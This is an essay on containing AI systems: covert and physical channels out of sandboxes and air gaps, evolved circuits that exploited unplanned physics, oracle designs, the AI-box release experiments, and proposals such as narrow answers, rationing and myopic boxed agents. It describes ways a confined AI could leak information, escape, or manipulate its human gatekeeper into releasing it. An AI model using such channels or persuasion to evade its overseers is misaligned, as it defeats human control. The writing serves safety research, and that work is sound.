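Moskowitz and Kang show that even a channel with zero capacity can be unsafe. Suppose a noiseless channel takes one clock tick to send the first bit, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero because capacity measures the long-run rate, which falls to zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error after 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang propose that designers also set a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy.

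### Lipner's reply and two decades of searching

Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, which does research for the US government, responded to Lampson in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). He proposed stopping storage leaks with the military's rules for classified documents, under which a program that reads secret data can't write to anything with a lower classification. A program can also signal through a covert channel by changing the load on the system, but only if another program can measure how long things take. Lipner therefore suggested giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with its own activity, so that it couldn't detect when it had waited for the processor.

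But the people at the terminals have their own clocks. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, reports Lipner's conclusion that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little effect on a system's efficiency. Closing the covert channels, however, seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and he thought it might well be impossible where programs share physical resources.

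Some engineers believed that covert channels were too slow and noisy to matter. T. H. Van Vleck, who worked on the Multics operating system, recalls on the website Multicians that he said so to a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs running on a large, busy machine at MIT. Text typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X where a letter had been lost. The first program sent the text by affecting which pages of a public file were in memory, and the second received it by timing how long the pages took to read. Both did only things that the system allowed. Van Vleck concluded that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel, and that closing such channels would mean leaving the processor idle when it could be doing work.

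Millen had a similar shock just after proving mathematically that the core of an experimental secure system obeyed the accepted model of access control. The system's designer explained that a program with access to secrets could signal to one without by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model covered access to files, not the disk quota. Millen (1987) pointed out that even an error message denying a program access gives it information.

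Researchers responded by developing systematic ways to search for covert channels. In Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, which the Purdue slides describe, each row is a resource, each column is an operation, and each cell records whether the operation can read or change the resource. An analyst then looks for resources that a secret program can change and an outside program can read. This is much better than guessing, though the analyst still has to think of which resources to list. Other methods traced every possible flow of information through a formal description of the system, but they tended to report channels that didn't exist.

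By 1999 designers had several ways to slow a covert channel, such as adding small random errors to the system's clock or delaying every request a program makes to the operating system. Millen also mentions a design by Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann for a shared disk server with no covert channels, but nobody built it. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that high-assurance systems could never be entirely free of covert channels, because users also need reliability and speed. People outside the field kept asking whether anyone had used such a channel maliciously. According to Millen, Bob Morris finally answered yes at a workshop, without elaborating.

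Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a complete list. Every later guarantee seems to include a similar step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a machine-checked proof about how information flows through programs that direct AI agents, but the proof is "termination-insensitive", meaning it ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that an agent's actions leave its sandbox only through a monitor, assuming that the monitored channels are the only ones. These are reasonable ways to get a proof, provided that anyone relying on it checks what it leaves out.

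### A confined program that can search

Lampson saw the danger in the service's owner, who had chosen a way to leak data before the customer ran the program. According to Millen, such an attack requires someone to plant a program that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and leaks it slowly to a cooperating program, without either program setting off an alarm. This is a lot of work for a spy who can't see the machine in advance. A capable AI agent inside the machine could examine its surroundings, try things out and write the code on the spot. It would still need a receiver who knew what to look for, which is a real obstacle if the agent has no collaborator outside.

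*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well AI can search for leaks. The researchers used language models to search the iPhone's operating system for side channels, which reveal information without any deliberate sender. Their system found 39 previously unreported ways of measuring the phone's activity. With these and the known ones, an ordinary app with no special permissions could tell which of 100 websites the user was visiting 96.7% of the time. Accuracy was still 90.1% when the researchers excluded every channel from earlier studies, so a defender who had blocked all the published channels would have gained very little.

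People designed the search; it wasn't the work of a confined program trying to get out. Separate checks threw out the models' mistaken suggestions. The same people also reported the results to Apple, so defenders can use the method too. But a defender has to find every channel that matters, because one is enough for the program.

However intelligent a program is, it can't leak more than one bit per hour through a channel that operators have actually limited to that rate. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts this but argues that a limit on leaked bits no longer limits the harm. Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic agent can work out which single fact in a customer's record would hurt her most, such as whether she has a certain diagnosis, and use the channel to leak only that. The risk isn't entirely new, because a human thief could also have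 written a program to leak just that fact, but the thief had to choose the fact without having seen the record.

Lowering the capacity further does little to prevent a one-bit leak. Operators have more control over what data the program receives. Lampson's cautious customer gave the service only the data it needed, and a program can't leak a diagnosis that it never received and can't infer.

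## Physical isolation and circuits that used unplanned physics

Lampson's strictest rule more or less required the confined program to have a computer to itself. An air gap comes close to meeting that requirement, since data can then pass in and out only by hand. Synac's glossary entry *air gap* gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

An air gap removes a machine's remote connections, so nobody outside can log in to it and a program on it can't reach the internet, whatever permissions the program has obtained. The offline training that OpenAI adopted after July 2026 doesn't go this far.

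### What still crosses an air gap

An air-gapped computer draws electricity and gives off heat, sound and radio waves. Staff repair it on site, new data and software arrive on disks or USB drives, and somebody reads the output.

Security researchers have shown that signals can cross an air gap through a machine's physical emissions. How much this matters depends on distance, shielding and rate. Suppose a receiver two metres away can extract 100 bits per second from a radio signal much weaker than the background noise. In open space the signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so at 100 metres the receiver gets 1/2,500 of the power. For a signal this weak, the highest reliable rate falls roughly in proportion to its power, so the receiver gets one bit every 25 seconds. A metal enclosure that lets through 1% of the power reduces this to one bit every 42 minutes.

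At two metres, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in about five seconds. At 100 metres it would take three and a half hours, or about fifteen days with the enclosure as well. At that last rate, a two-terabyte file of weights would take over a billion years. But an employee could carry the same file out on a disk in ten minutes, which is about 27 gigabits per second. Operators who worry about theft of the weights should probably search departing staff for storage devices before they install copper shielding.

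Some researchers have tried to design a room that almost nothing can enter or leave. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an AI that earns rewards only while its human operator stays in a closed room. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), describes such a room in detail. Layers of near-vacuum surround it, with airtight doors and a pressure sensor connected to dynamite. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through a glass box. Blocking one particular beam ends the session, which disables the dynamite, lets air into the vacuum layers and unlocks the doors.

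Unless the room is in orbit, though, it needs a solid support, and vibrations can travel through that support. The paper describes these vibrations as the hardest leak to stop, and proposes damping them until there is a known limit on how many bits get through. It also considers muons and neutrinos, subatomic particles that pass through the whole structure and that the operator could in theory block in a pattern. The operator still leaves the room knowing whatever the AI has told him, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that he is the one route by which the AI can affect the world.

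*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) suggests keeping several superintelligences in separate boxes, where they check one another's work through a single auditable interface and have no contact with people. The scheme depends on the boxes, but their construction, including defences against radio, sound and heat, is outside the paper's scope. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes Guillotine, a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) that James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose for sandboxing powerful models. Their design starts from the machinery and would combine an air gap, limits enforced by hardware, and fail-safes, much as a nuclear plant has a containment structure.

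### Thompson's tone circuit

People who doubt that physical isolation would contain an AI system often cite two experiments on circuits. In each, an automatic search with no understanding of physics produced circuits that relied on physical effects nobody had planned.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. *Evolution in Materio* describes an FPGA as an array of logic cells connected to their neighbours, where settings loaded from memory determine how the cells are wired. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell computed and where its signals went.

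The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, and one cycle of a tone lasts around 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the cells couldn't tell the tones apart.

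He used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, starting with fifty random strings of settings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the chip ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the string by how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. For each of the other 49, the computer chose parents with a preference for high scores, usually combined two strings, and flipped two or three bits at random.

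None of the first fifty circuits could do any part of the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in photographs of an oscilloscope, which displays voltages, but occasional stray spikes persisted until around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson searched for cells that he could hold at a constant value without affecting it. This left a working part of just 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. The effect was slight for those in one corner, but the circuit worked very badly when he held constant a cell whose result went nowhere. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not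 establish which.

The circuit also depended on temperature, because it relied only on the natural timing of its components, which changes with heat. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range it was exposed to during the search, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was wrong for a small fraction of the time.

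Retellings make the circuit sound more delicate than Thompson's tests showed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, describes it as working only at the laboratory's specific temperature and exploiting the manufacturing quirks of its particular chip. Thompson did suspect that another chip of the same model would not run it properly, but in this paper he tested only a different region of the same chip. The best circuit scored about 7% worse there, so it did depend on the particular silicon it used. But another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and the search recovered perfect performance after only 100 more generations.

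### Bird and Layzell's radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. The search could connect ten transistors in any arrangement through a board of programmable switches. The target was 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors, the components that usually set the timing. Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was noise, so that the search had something to improve on.

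Half of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were stable enough to pass as an oscillation during the two-millisecond test. The printed metal tracks on the board served as an aerial. The output voltage of many of the failed oscillators also rose when a person's hand came near.

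Other circuits in the project depended on laboratory equipment. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Several earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. A simulated oscillator didn't oscillate, even though the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real one.

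### Whether an AI model could do the same

The two experiments show that an engineer's description of a machine omits some of what the machine physically does, and that a search can exploit the omitted behavior. Thompson explains that nobody could design a large circuit while keeping track of every interaction between its pieces of metal and silicon. Engineers therefore divide the circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, so that they can treat each part as simple logic.

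A trained model runs on chips designed to fit this description. Bird and Layzell give three conditions under which a device can form new sensors: it exists in the physical world, its basic parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to many kinds of outside influence. A server meets the first condition but largely fails the other two, because the processor's wiring is fixed at the factory and the voltages for 0 and 1 are far enough apart that small disturbances rarely matter. Training a model changes numbers in memory but not the circuits. The same weights also give practically the same answers on another set of chips, which would be surprising if the model relied on quirks of the first set.

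The model also lacks the feedback that both searches had. Thompson's search tried about a quarter of a million settings on the physical chip and scored each one. Ordinary training scores a model's answers, not the radio noise its processors give off, so it doesn't tend to select for a useful signal. To send one deliberately, a model would need some way to learn which attempts were received.

A computer's physics still matters when its wiring is fixed. An agent that can run programs affects how hard the processor works, and therefore its heat and power use, so it could still try to signal in the way Lampson feared. Researchers have also found that programs can corrupt neighbouring data in some dense memory chips, which shouldn't be possible according to the software's model of memory. An agent with permission to program FPGAs or run laboratory equipment would be much closer to the conditions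 of the two experiments, so operators who rely on a physical boundary have good reason to deny it that access.

### The claim that hardware cannot contain an AI

The radio has nonetheless become a standard example in arguments about AI risk. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom alludes to it. The newest retelling is in *AI Finds A Way*, where Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include it among 26 anecdotes of AI producing results that surprised its makers. They conclude that people can rely less on typical constraints as these systems become more capable. LessWrong's entry *ai boxing containment* goes further, mentioning the speculative possibility that a boxed AI might free itself using unknown physics.

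The reasoning seems to be that if a crude search found a radio, a superintelligence would find something much better, but this skips several steps. The radio let signals into the circuit, and the experiment gives no example of a machine sending its contents out. The search also found no new physics. Capacitance, heat and radio were all in the textbooks, and the designers had left them out of their description because circuits normally work without them. The experiments are therefore evidence that designers overlook known effects. They give no particular reason to expect an escape by unknown physics, though it is impossible to rule one out. Dharna and colleagues say that the search could exploit these effects only because it ran in a physical medium and not in a simplified simulation.

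The claim still holds in a more modest form. Designers can't be sure they have listed every physical channel, just as Lampson couldn't be sure of listing every channel in software. The radio also counts against Negozio's assumption that if nobody detects a hidden message, nobody has received it. In the laboratory, the circuits were receiving signals before the researchers realised there were any.

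Barriers that weaken whole classes of signal seem better than patches for each known leak. A metal enclosure weakens even radio signals that its builders never considered, though it does much less to reduce vibration. Distance weakens both. Thompson proposed making circuits more robust by testing each one on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's quirks would score badly. A similar approach might help with containment. Operators could occasionally move a model between machines, which would disrupt any signal that depended on a particular one.

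### Walls of known strength

A prison architect knows roughly how high a person can climb and how much he can lift, and these limits have hardly changed in a century. Nobody can give similar figures for what an AI model will be able to work out, so a sandbox that contains this year's models may fail with next year's. But some limits on an isolated computer don't depend on how capable its software is. A processor can't radiate more power than it draws, and no software can get a signal through a wall that absorbs it.

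A model is harder to contain than a prisoner in one respect. A prison wall only has to stop something as large as a person, but a few bits can be enough to leak a small secret from a computer, and no real barrier blocks all information. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI can't be contained, repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". He may well be right if leakproof means that no information ever gets out.

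Physical isolation is most useful for reducing the ways in and out of a system to a few known ones that people can watch. A server on a network may exchange data with thousands of other machines, far faster than anyone could follow. An air-gapped room might have only a door, a power line, a cooling system and a screen. Staff can record every disk that comes in and destroy it afterwards, and a second engineer can watch the one doing repairs. Prison guards likewise concentrate on the gate, because the walls rarely fail but visitors and staff can bring in phones.

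*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) gives the example of shutting a superintelligent AI in a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal that blocks radio waves. It notes that isolating the AI completely would mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. The paper also reports Bostrom's view that even restricting the AI to minimal communication can't fully guarantee safety.

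## A question-answering machine with a human guard

An isolated computer is useful only if somebody reads its screen. Some researchers have therefore proposed making the screen the only output channel. They call such a system an oracle, meaning a very capable AI that is kept isolated and only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name. A chatbot without tools is like an oracle in that it only answers, but it isn't isolated, and millions of people read what it writes.

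The standard analysis is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the main reason for preferring an oracle to an AI that acts for itself. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an AI to act in the world, each would need to give it their own values, and they would never agree on which one was safe. But they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong infers that a safe oracle must be far easier to specify.

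This seems right about the machine, but the disagreement about values moves to the people who ask the questions. An accurate oracle would help a dictator as readily as a doctor, and Armstrong accepts that owners could use one selfishly or destructively.

### Walls, short answers and motives

Armstrong would start with physical barriers. He describes an airless metal cage inside a concrete bunker, with explosives around it and a gatekeeper willing to set them off. The gatekeeper reads the contained system's output and can decide to release the system. The question-answering system, or oracle, would control no machinery. Simple barriers are better than clever ones because a capable system might hack an electronic lock but couldn't break down a wall without machinery.

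Operators can also restrict the oracle's answers. If it can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it needs much longer to persuade anyone of anything. Erasing its memory after each run makes it harder for the oracle to carry out long plans. Armstrong thinks restricting its input is less useful, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions, and people can't tell how much their questions reveal.

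Operators could then check a random sample of the answers. They would have to pick the sample after the oracle had answered, since an oracle that recognised a test question might answer it differently. They could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. If the oracles are different enough, a lie would go undetected only if they all happened to tell the same one. Armstrong is less keen on leaving a forbidden temptation within reach to see whether the system takes it, because this would catch only a system too stupid to recognise the trap.

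The rest of his analysis considers three ways of controlling the oracle's goals. Programmers could write rules, such as "stay in the box". But they would have to define "stay" so that it allows waste heat to leave the box but not a laser beam, and define the oracle so that the rule covers every copy and near-copy of it. They could instead train the oracle with rewards from people, which avoids the need for these definitions but gives it practice in manipulation, because it learns which responses get people to hand out rewards. Or they could write down a goal in mathematical form and adjust it, for example by making later rewards count for less. If a reward loses half its value every hour, a reward a day away is worth less than a ten-millionth of one now, so a plan that takes a week isn't worth starting. This is less reassuring if the system is fast, because it could do a lot in an hour.

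Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful system without human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". Wanting to answer questions is still a goal, and a system could serve it by acquiring more computers or by creating a world that contained only easy questions. Boxing an oracle therefore doesn't remove the need to get its goals right. Armstrong largely agrees. He calls his survey of the methods "a generally discouraging exercise" and says operators should always use the physical methods, but that these aren't enough. The weakness he stresses most is the people who read the answers.

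### The AI-box experiments

People used to tell Yudkowsky that nothing an AI said could make them release it if they had firmly decided not to. In 2002 he began testing this with a game. He played the AI, the other person played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both let him out. These two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, but Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for later players:

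- The AI player may promise anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and it works.
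- The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and may not consult anybody.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Counting his two earlier wins, gatekeepers released him in three of five games.

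Justin Corwin ran 26 trials. The entry *ai boxing containment* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, notes that he set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. It doesn't count Corwin's results separately, but says that gatekeepers released both men on "many - but not all - occasions". Others have played since, and the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* also released the AI.

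Yudkowsky set out to test the claim that no gatekeeper who had resolved to refuse could be persuaded to release the AI. One honest counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and a human player succeeded three times. The results don't establish how often a real gatekeeper would give in, because three releases in five games are compatible with an underlying rate from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper had $10 or $20 to gain by refusing, but only one of the three in which the gatekeeper had thousands to lose by agreeing. Higher stakes may make people more likely to refuse, but chance alone would put both low-stakes games among the three releases 30% of the time. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

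Secrecy makes the results harder to use. Yudkowsky withholds the transcripts because he expects people who read the winning argument to say that it wouldn't have worked on them, and they probably would say so. But without transcripts nobody can train guards to resist the argument, or find out whether it would work outside the game. Outsiders also can't rule out that some gatekeepers agreed to report a release because they thought the public ought to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky says that he used no trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way".

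The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky said his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine giving in, but the three who offered larger sums seemed to him merely curious. People who enjoy arguing about hypothetical AI for two hours may be unusually willing to follow an argument to its conclusion, which would make them worse guards.

Because a human plays the AI, the game can either understate or overstate the risk of release. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, and it could keep arguing for months. But a gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing will happen if he opens the box, and the rules let the AI player invent any evidence he likes. A real system that promised a cure for cancer would have to produce one. If people used what it produced, though, it might not need to be released. If a real laboratory built a dangerous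 machine from the system's blueprint, containment would have failed, even though the protocol doesn't count accepting the blueprint as a loss for the gatekeeper.

Laboratories can also avoid giving one person sole power. They can separate the people who read the answers from the people who could connect a cable, and require several people in the second group to agree before anyone does so. If two guards would each give in one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both would give in only one time in a hundred. But an argument that persuades one guard may well persuade a colleague with the same training. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but left this to others.

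### Persuading strangers and persuading a guard

Researchers can now measure how well a machine persuades people by testing a language model, instead of having a human play the machine. In *Import AI 414*, Clark describes an experiment by a large international group of researchers in which the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at leading others towards an answer, whether it was right or wrong. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the model.) The wrong answers matter more for an oracle, because its users often can't check what it tells them.

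The experiment is good evidence that text from a machine can persuade people, but it didn't measure how often a guard would release the system. A stranger who answers questions in an experiment usually loses little by changing his mind. A guard has a rule to follow, knows that the system may be trying to manipulate him, and could lose his job or much worse. Even if a machine were twice as persuasive as a person, and this doubled a release rate of one in a million, the rate would still be very small.

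Some differences favour the oracle. A guard may work with it for years, come to rely on it and find it right nearly every time, whereas a stranger in an experiment may deal with the machine only once. Armstrong expects an oracle to look for each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries within the institution. He also points out that altruism doesn't protect a guard, since the system can offer an end to poverty and disease. The oracle wouldn't need to persuade anyone if it became so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off.

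To test a guard's firmness directly, researchers could have current models play the AI against trained guards with something real to lose, and publish the transcripts. Until someone does this, it is sensible to assume that we don't know how well a single guard would hold firm.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In 2010 David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, which he called a "leakproof singularity". By "singularity" he meant a rapid series of machines in which each designs a more intelligent successor. Developers would let this happen only inside a simulated world, and they would let nothing out until they knew it was safe.

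He argued that if no information leaves the system, its developers can't observe it, so they can't learn whether it is safe or get any use from it. But if they do observe it, what they see affects what they do next, even if the system never addresses them. For example, engineers who watch a simulated society invent a better battery will build that battery themselves.

Chalmers was also concerned about information going into the system. A system that knows nothing about people would find it harder to work out how to manipulate them. Language models don't offer this protection, because their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, including books on salesmanship.

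The dilemma is sound if the only options are no leak and some leak. It does not settle the practical questions of how much information gets out, in what form, and what people do with it. Most replies to Chalmers concern those questions.

### Narrowing the channel

An answer that the oracle selects from *N* possibilities carries at most log₂ *N* bits. Suppose a company has two candidate drugs but only enough money to test one, and asks the oracle which is more likely to work. The answer carries at most one bit. At worst, a hostile oracle can send the company to the weaker drug, which would then give disappointing results in a properly run trial.

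The safety of a one-bit answer also depends on the question. "Should we connect you to the hospital's network?" has a one-bit answer, but acting on a yes could be dangerous. Because the oracle can produce only two outcomes, the operators need to be sure beforehand that both are acceptable. This gets harder as the questions accumulate, since twenty yes-or-no answers can steer people towards any of about a million outcomes.

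The operators must also make sure that the oracle's answer conveys only one bit. If the oracle may take up to an hour, and they can see to the second when it answers, the delay can carry nearly 12 more bits. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and releasing every answer on the hour closes it.

| Form of answer | Upper limit on information | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Compare a random sample with what people find out for themselves |
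| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 bits | The same |
| A probability to three figures | About 10 bits | Compare many forecasts with events |
| The two prime factors of a large number, smaller first | 1 bit, if software discards wrong answers | Multiply them |
| A formal proof | Thousands of bits or more | A program checks every step |
| A page of free text | About 18,000 bits, for 3,000 characters from a set of 64 | Expert judgement |

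The prime factors of a large number are a nearly ideal answer. Finding them may take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. Since only one pair is correct, the oracle can't hide a message in the factors, though it can still choose whether to give them.

If the oracle writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Operators can then trust the result however clever or dishonest the oracle is, provided that the checker is sound and somebody has stated the theorem correctly. But a theorem has many valid proofs, and the oracle's choice between them could carry a message to anyone who reads the proof. Cautious operators could have the checker report only whether the proof passed, then delete it. They would receive one bit they could rely on, but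 they would lose whatever the proof might have taught them, which mathematicians often value more than the result.

Now suppose the company asks for a plan to bring its new drug to market. The plan needs several pages, so the operators can't limit it to a few bits. Thousands of different plans would look reasonable, and nobody can see why the oracle chose this one. No program can check whether the plan is good, because that depends on how regulators, suppliers and patients behave over several years. Experts can review it, but persuasive text could mislead them. The company could break the plan into yes-or-no questions, each with two tolerable outcomes, but it would then have to think of the questions, which is most of the work of planning.

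### Grading the contact and rationing the uses

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered Chalmers in 2012 with a graded protocol. It ranks confined systems by how freely they may communicate, from full contact with the outside world, through text alone and short fixed answers, to a completely sealed machine. Operators can start near the sealed end and relax the restrictions one step at a time if they have grounds to.

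A graded scheme turns Chalmers's dilemma into a series of smaller decisions, which seems an improvement. But it doesn't specify what evidence would justify the next step, and operators will nearly always be under pressure to allow more contact, because each step makes the system more useful. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes only that his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

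Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, treat the box as a place for testing, because a careful team would want to test a very capable system before using it and the test itself might be dangerous. They require a container in which people can run tests safely and reliably, even on a system with unknown motives and abilities. They expect some systems to have reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy themselves onto the internet, or talk their developers into doing something dangerous. A good container therefore has to protect the accuracy of the test and the judgement of the staff as well as keep the system in.

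The same three researchers later divided the work into seven problems, which *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) lists. They include the trade-off between security and usability, human factors, tripwires (alarms that stop the system when it does something forbidden) and "graceful degradation" (when one part of the container fails, the rest should still limit the damage).

Turchin's own suggestion is to ration the oracle. He argues that the problems that really need a superhuman system, such as ageing, may call for a limited number of answers. Suppose each use has a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error. The chance of getting through *n* uses without one is

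(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This is about 90% for 1,000 uses, 37% for 10,000, and practically zero for 100,000. So moderately reliable safeguards may do for a system that people consult rarely, but they would be hopeless for a product that answers millions of questions a day. Turchin also recommends using the oracle to make itself unnecessary. For instance, it could write a narrower program that searches for life-extending drugs, and the operators would then run that program instead.

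It is difficult to know an oracle's error rate. Armstrong thinks that a thousand exhaustive checks on randomly chosen answers would give a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness. That is true for everyday errors, but a thousand checks without a failure are still compatible with an error rate of about three in 1,000, which would leave only a 5% chance of another thousand uses without a failure. To be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000, operators would need about 30,000 flawless checks. They could also check only questions they were able to answer themselves, while the oracle would be built to answer questions they couldn't. Turchin's narrow program has a similar weakness, because a long program from an untrusted author is hard to check, more like the free-text plan than the prime factors.

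Turchin thinks rationing would not work for the most capable systems. On his rough scale, people could run an oracle of average human intelligence a billion times without risk to the world as a whole, but a vastly superhuman one would be too dangerous to consult even once. He would use the box to keep a system from becoming superintelligent, and he expects any box to fail eventually.

### Removing the reason to influence anyone

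All these measures are precautions in case the oracle wants to get out. Other designs are meant to set its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing the outside world.

The counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. A random device erases some answers, say one in a hundred, before anyone sees them, and people can read the rest. A machine later scores only the erased answers, by comparing them with what happened. An answer that nobody read can't have influenced events, so the oracle does best by predicting accurately. The method works for forecasts that a machine can score, such as next month's rainfall, but not for the plan, because a plan that nobody reads has no result to compare it with.

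Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter (2020), whose sealed room the last section described, allow a wider range of tasks. Their agent is "boxed" and "myopic". It runs in episodes of fixed length, and in each one it tries only to maximise the rewards it will receive before that episode ends. The operator in the room sets the task and gives the rewards, and the episode ends when he leaves. Anything the agent might cause in the outside world, such as a bank transfer or a large group of followers, would therefore come too late to affect its rewards, which removes the usual instrumental reason to seek power.

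The result is a theorem, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The room is sealed, so that during an episode the agent can't affect the outside world in a way that comes back and changes its reward.
- The agent starts with a collection of possible models of the world, and one of them is true. Another collection describes how a human mentor behaves and likewise includes the truth.
- A model in which rewards depend on outside events takes more memory to run than an equally accurate one in which they don't. The agent favours models that need little memory, so it should come to prefer the harmless kind.
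- The agent has far more computing power than anyone could supply.

The assumption about memory is probably the best one for a sceptic to attack. Suppose the agent came to believe that its reward was whatever number ends up in a certain file, even after the door opens. That belief would fit everything the agent has seen inside the room as well as the truth does, but it would give the agent a reason to care who controls the file next week. The designers argue that such a belief requires the agent to model part of the outside world, and that the extra memory this takes counts against the belief. This is plausible, but they assume it and don't prove it for every case.

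The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning it describes how the agent behaves after enough experience. Early on, the agent may hold wrong beliefs, and it learns partly by handing control to the mentor, which it does less often over time. In the long run, it should earn at least as much reward as the mentor would.

Even if every assumption holds, the agent still has reason to manipulate the operator, the only person it can reach. Its myopia doesn't discourage flattery or threats if they would get the operator to award a high score. The agent also has no reason to avoid harming people after the door opens, because it is indifferent to everything that happens then. It won't plant a harmful idea to gain power, but it may give the operator one if that earns a good score before the door opens.

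## Two proofs: what cannot be decided and what can be verified

The theorem about Cohen's boxed agent covers a single design, but two other proofs are much more general. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors published a proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence. In 2026 Moon and Varshney published a proof that a layer of ordinary software can hold any AI to a fixed policy, however intelligent it is. Both proofs appear to be sound, and they are compatible because they answer different questions.

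### Turing's halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and watching a program isn't a reliable way to tell which it will do. One Turing machine, an abstract machine that works on a tape, has only five internal states but runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Someone who gave up watching after 47 million steps would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it would never stop.

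The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose one did, called Halt. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses Halt to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If Halt returns "yes", Contrary runs for ever, and if Halt returns "no", Contrary stops.

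Contrary can take its own text as input. If Halt returns "yes, it will finish", Contrary runs forever. If Halt returns "no", Contrary stops at once. Halt is wrong either way, so no procedure can do what Halt is supposed to do.

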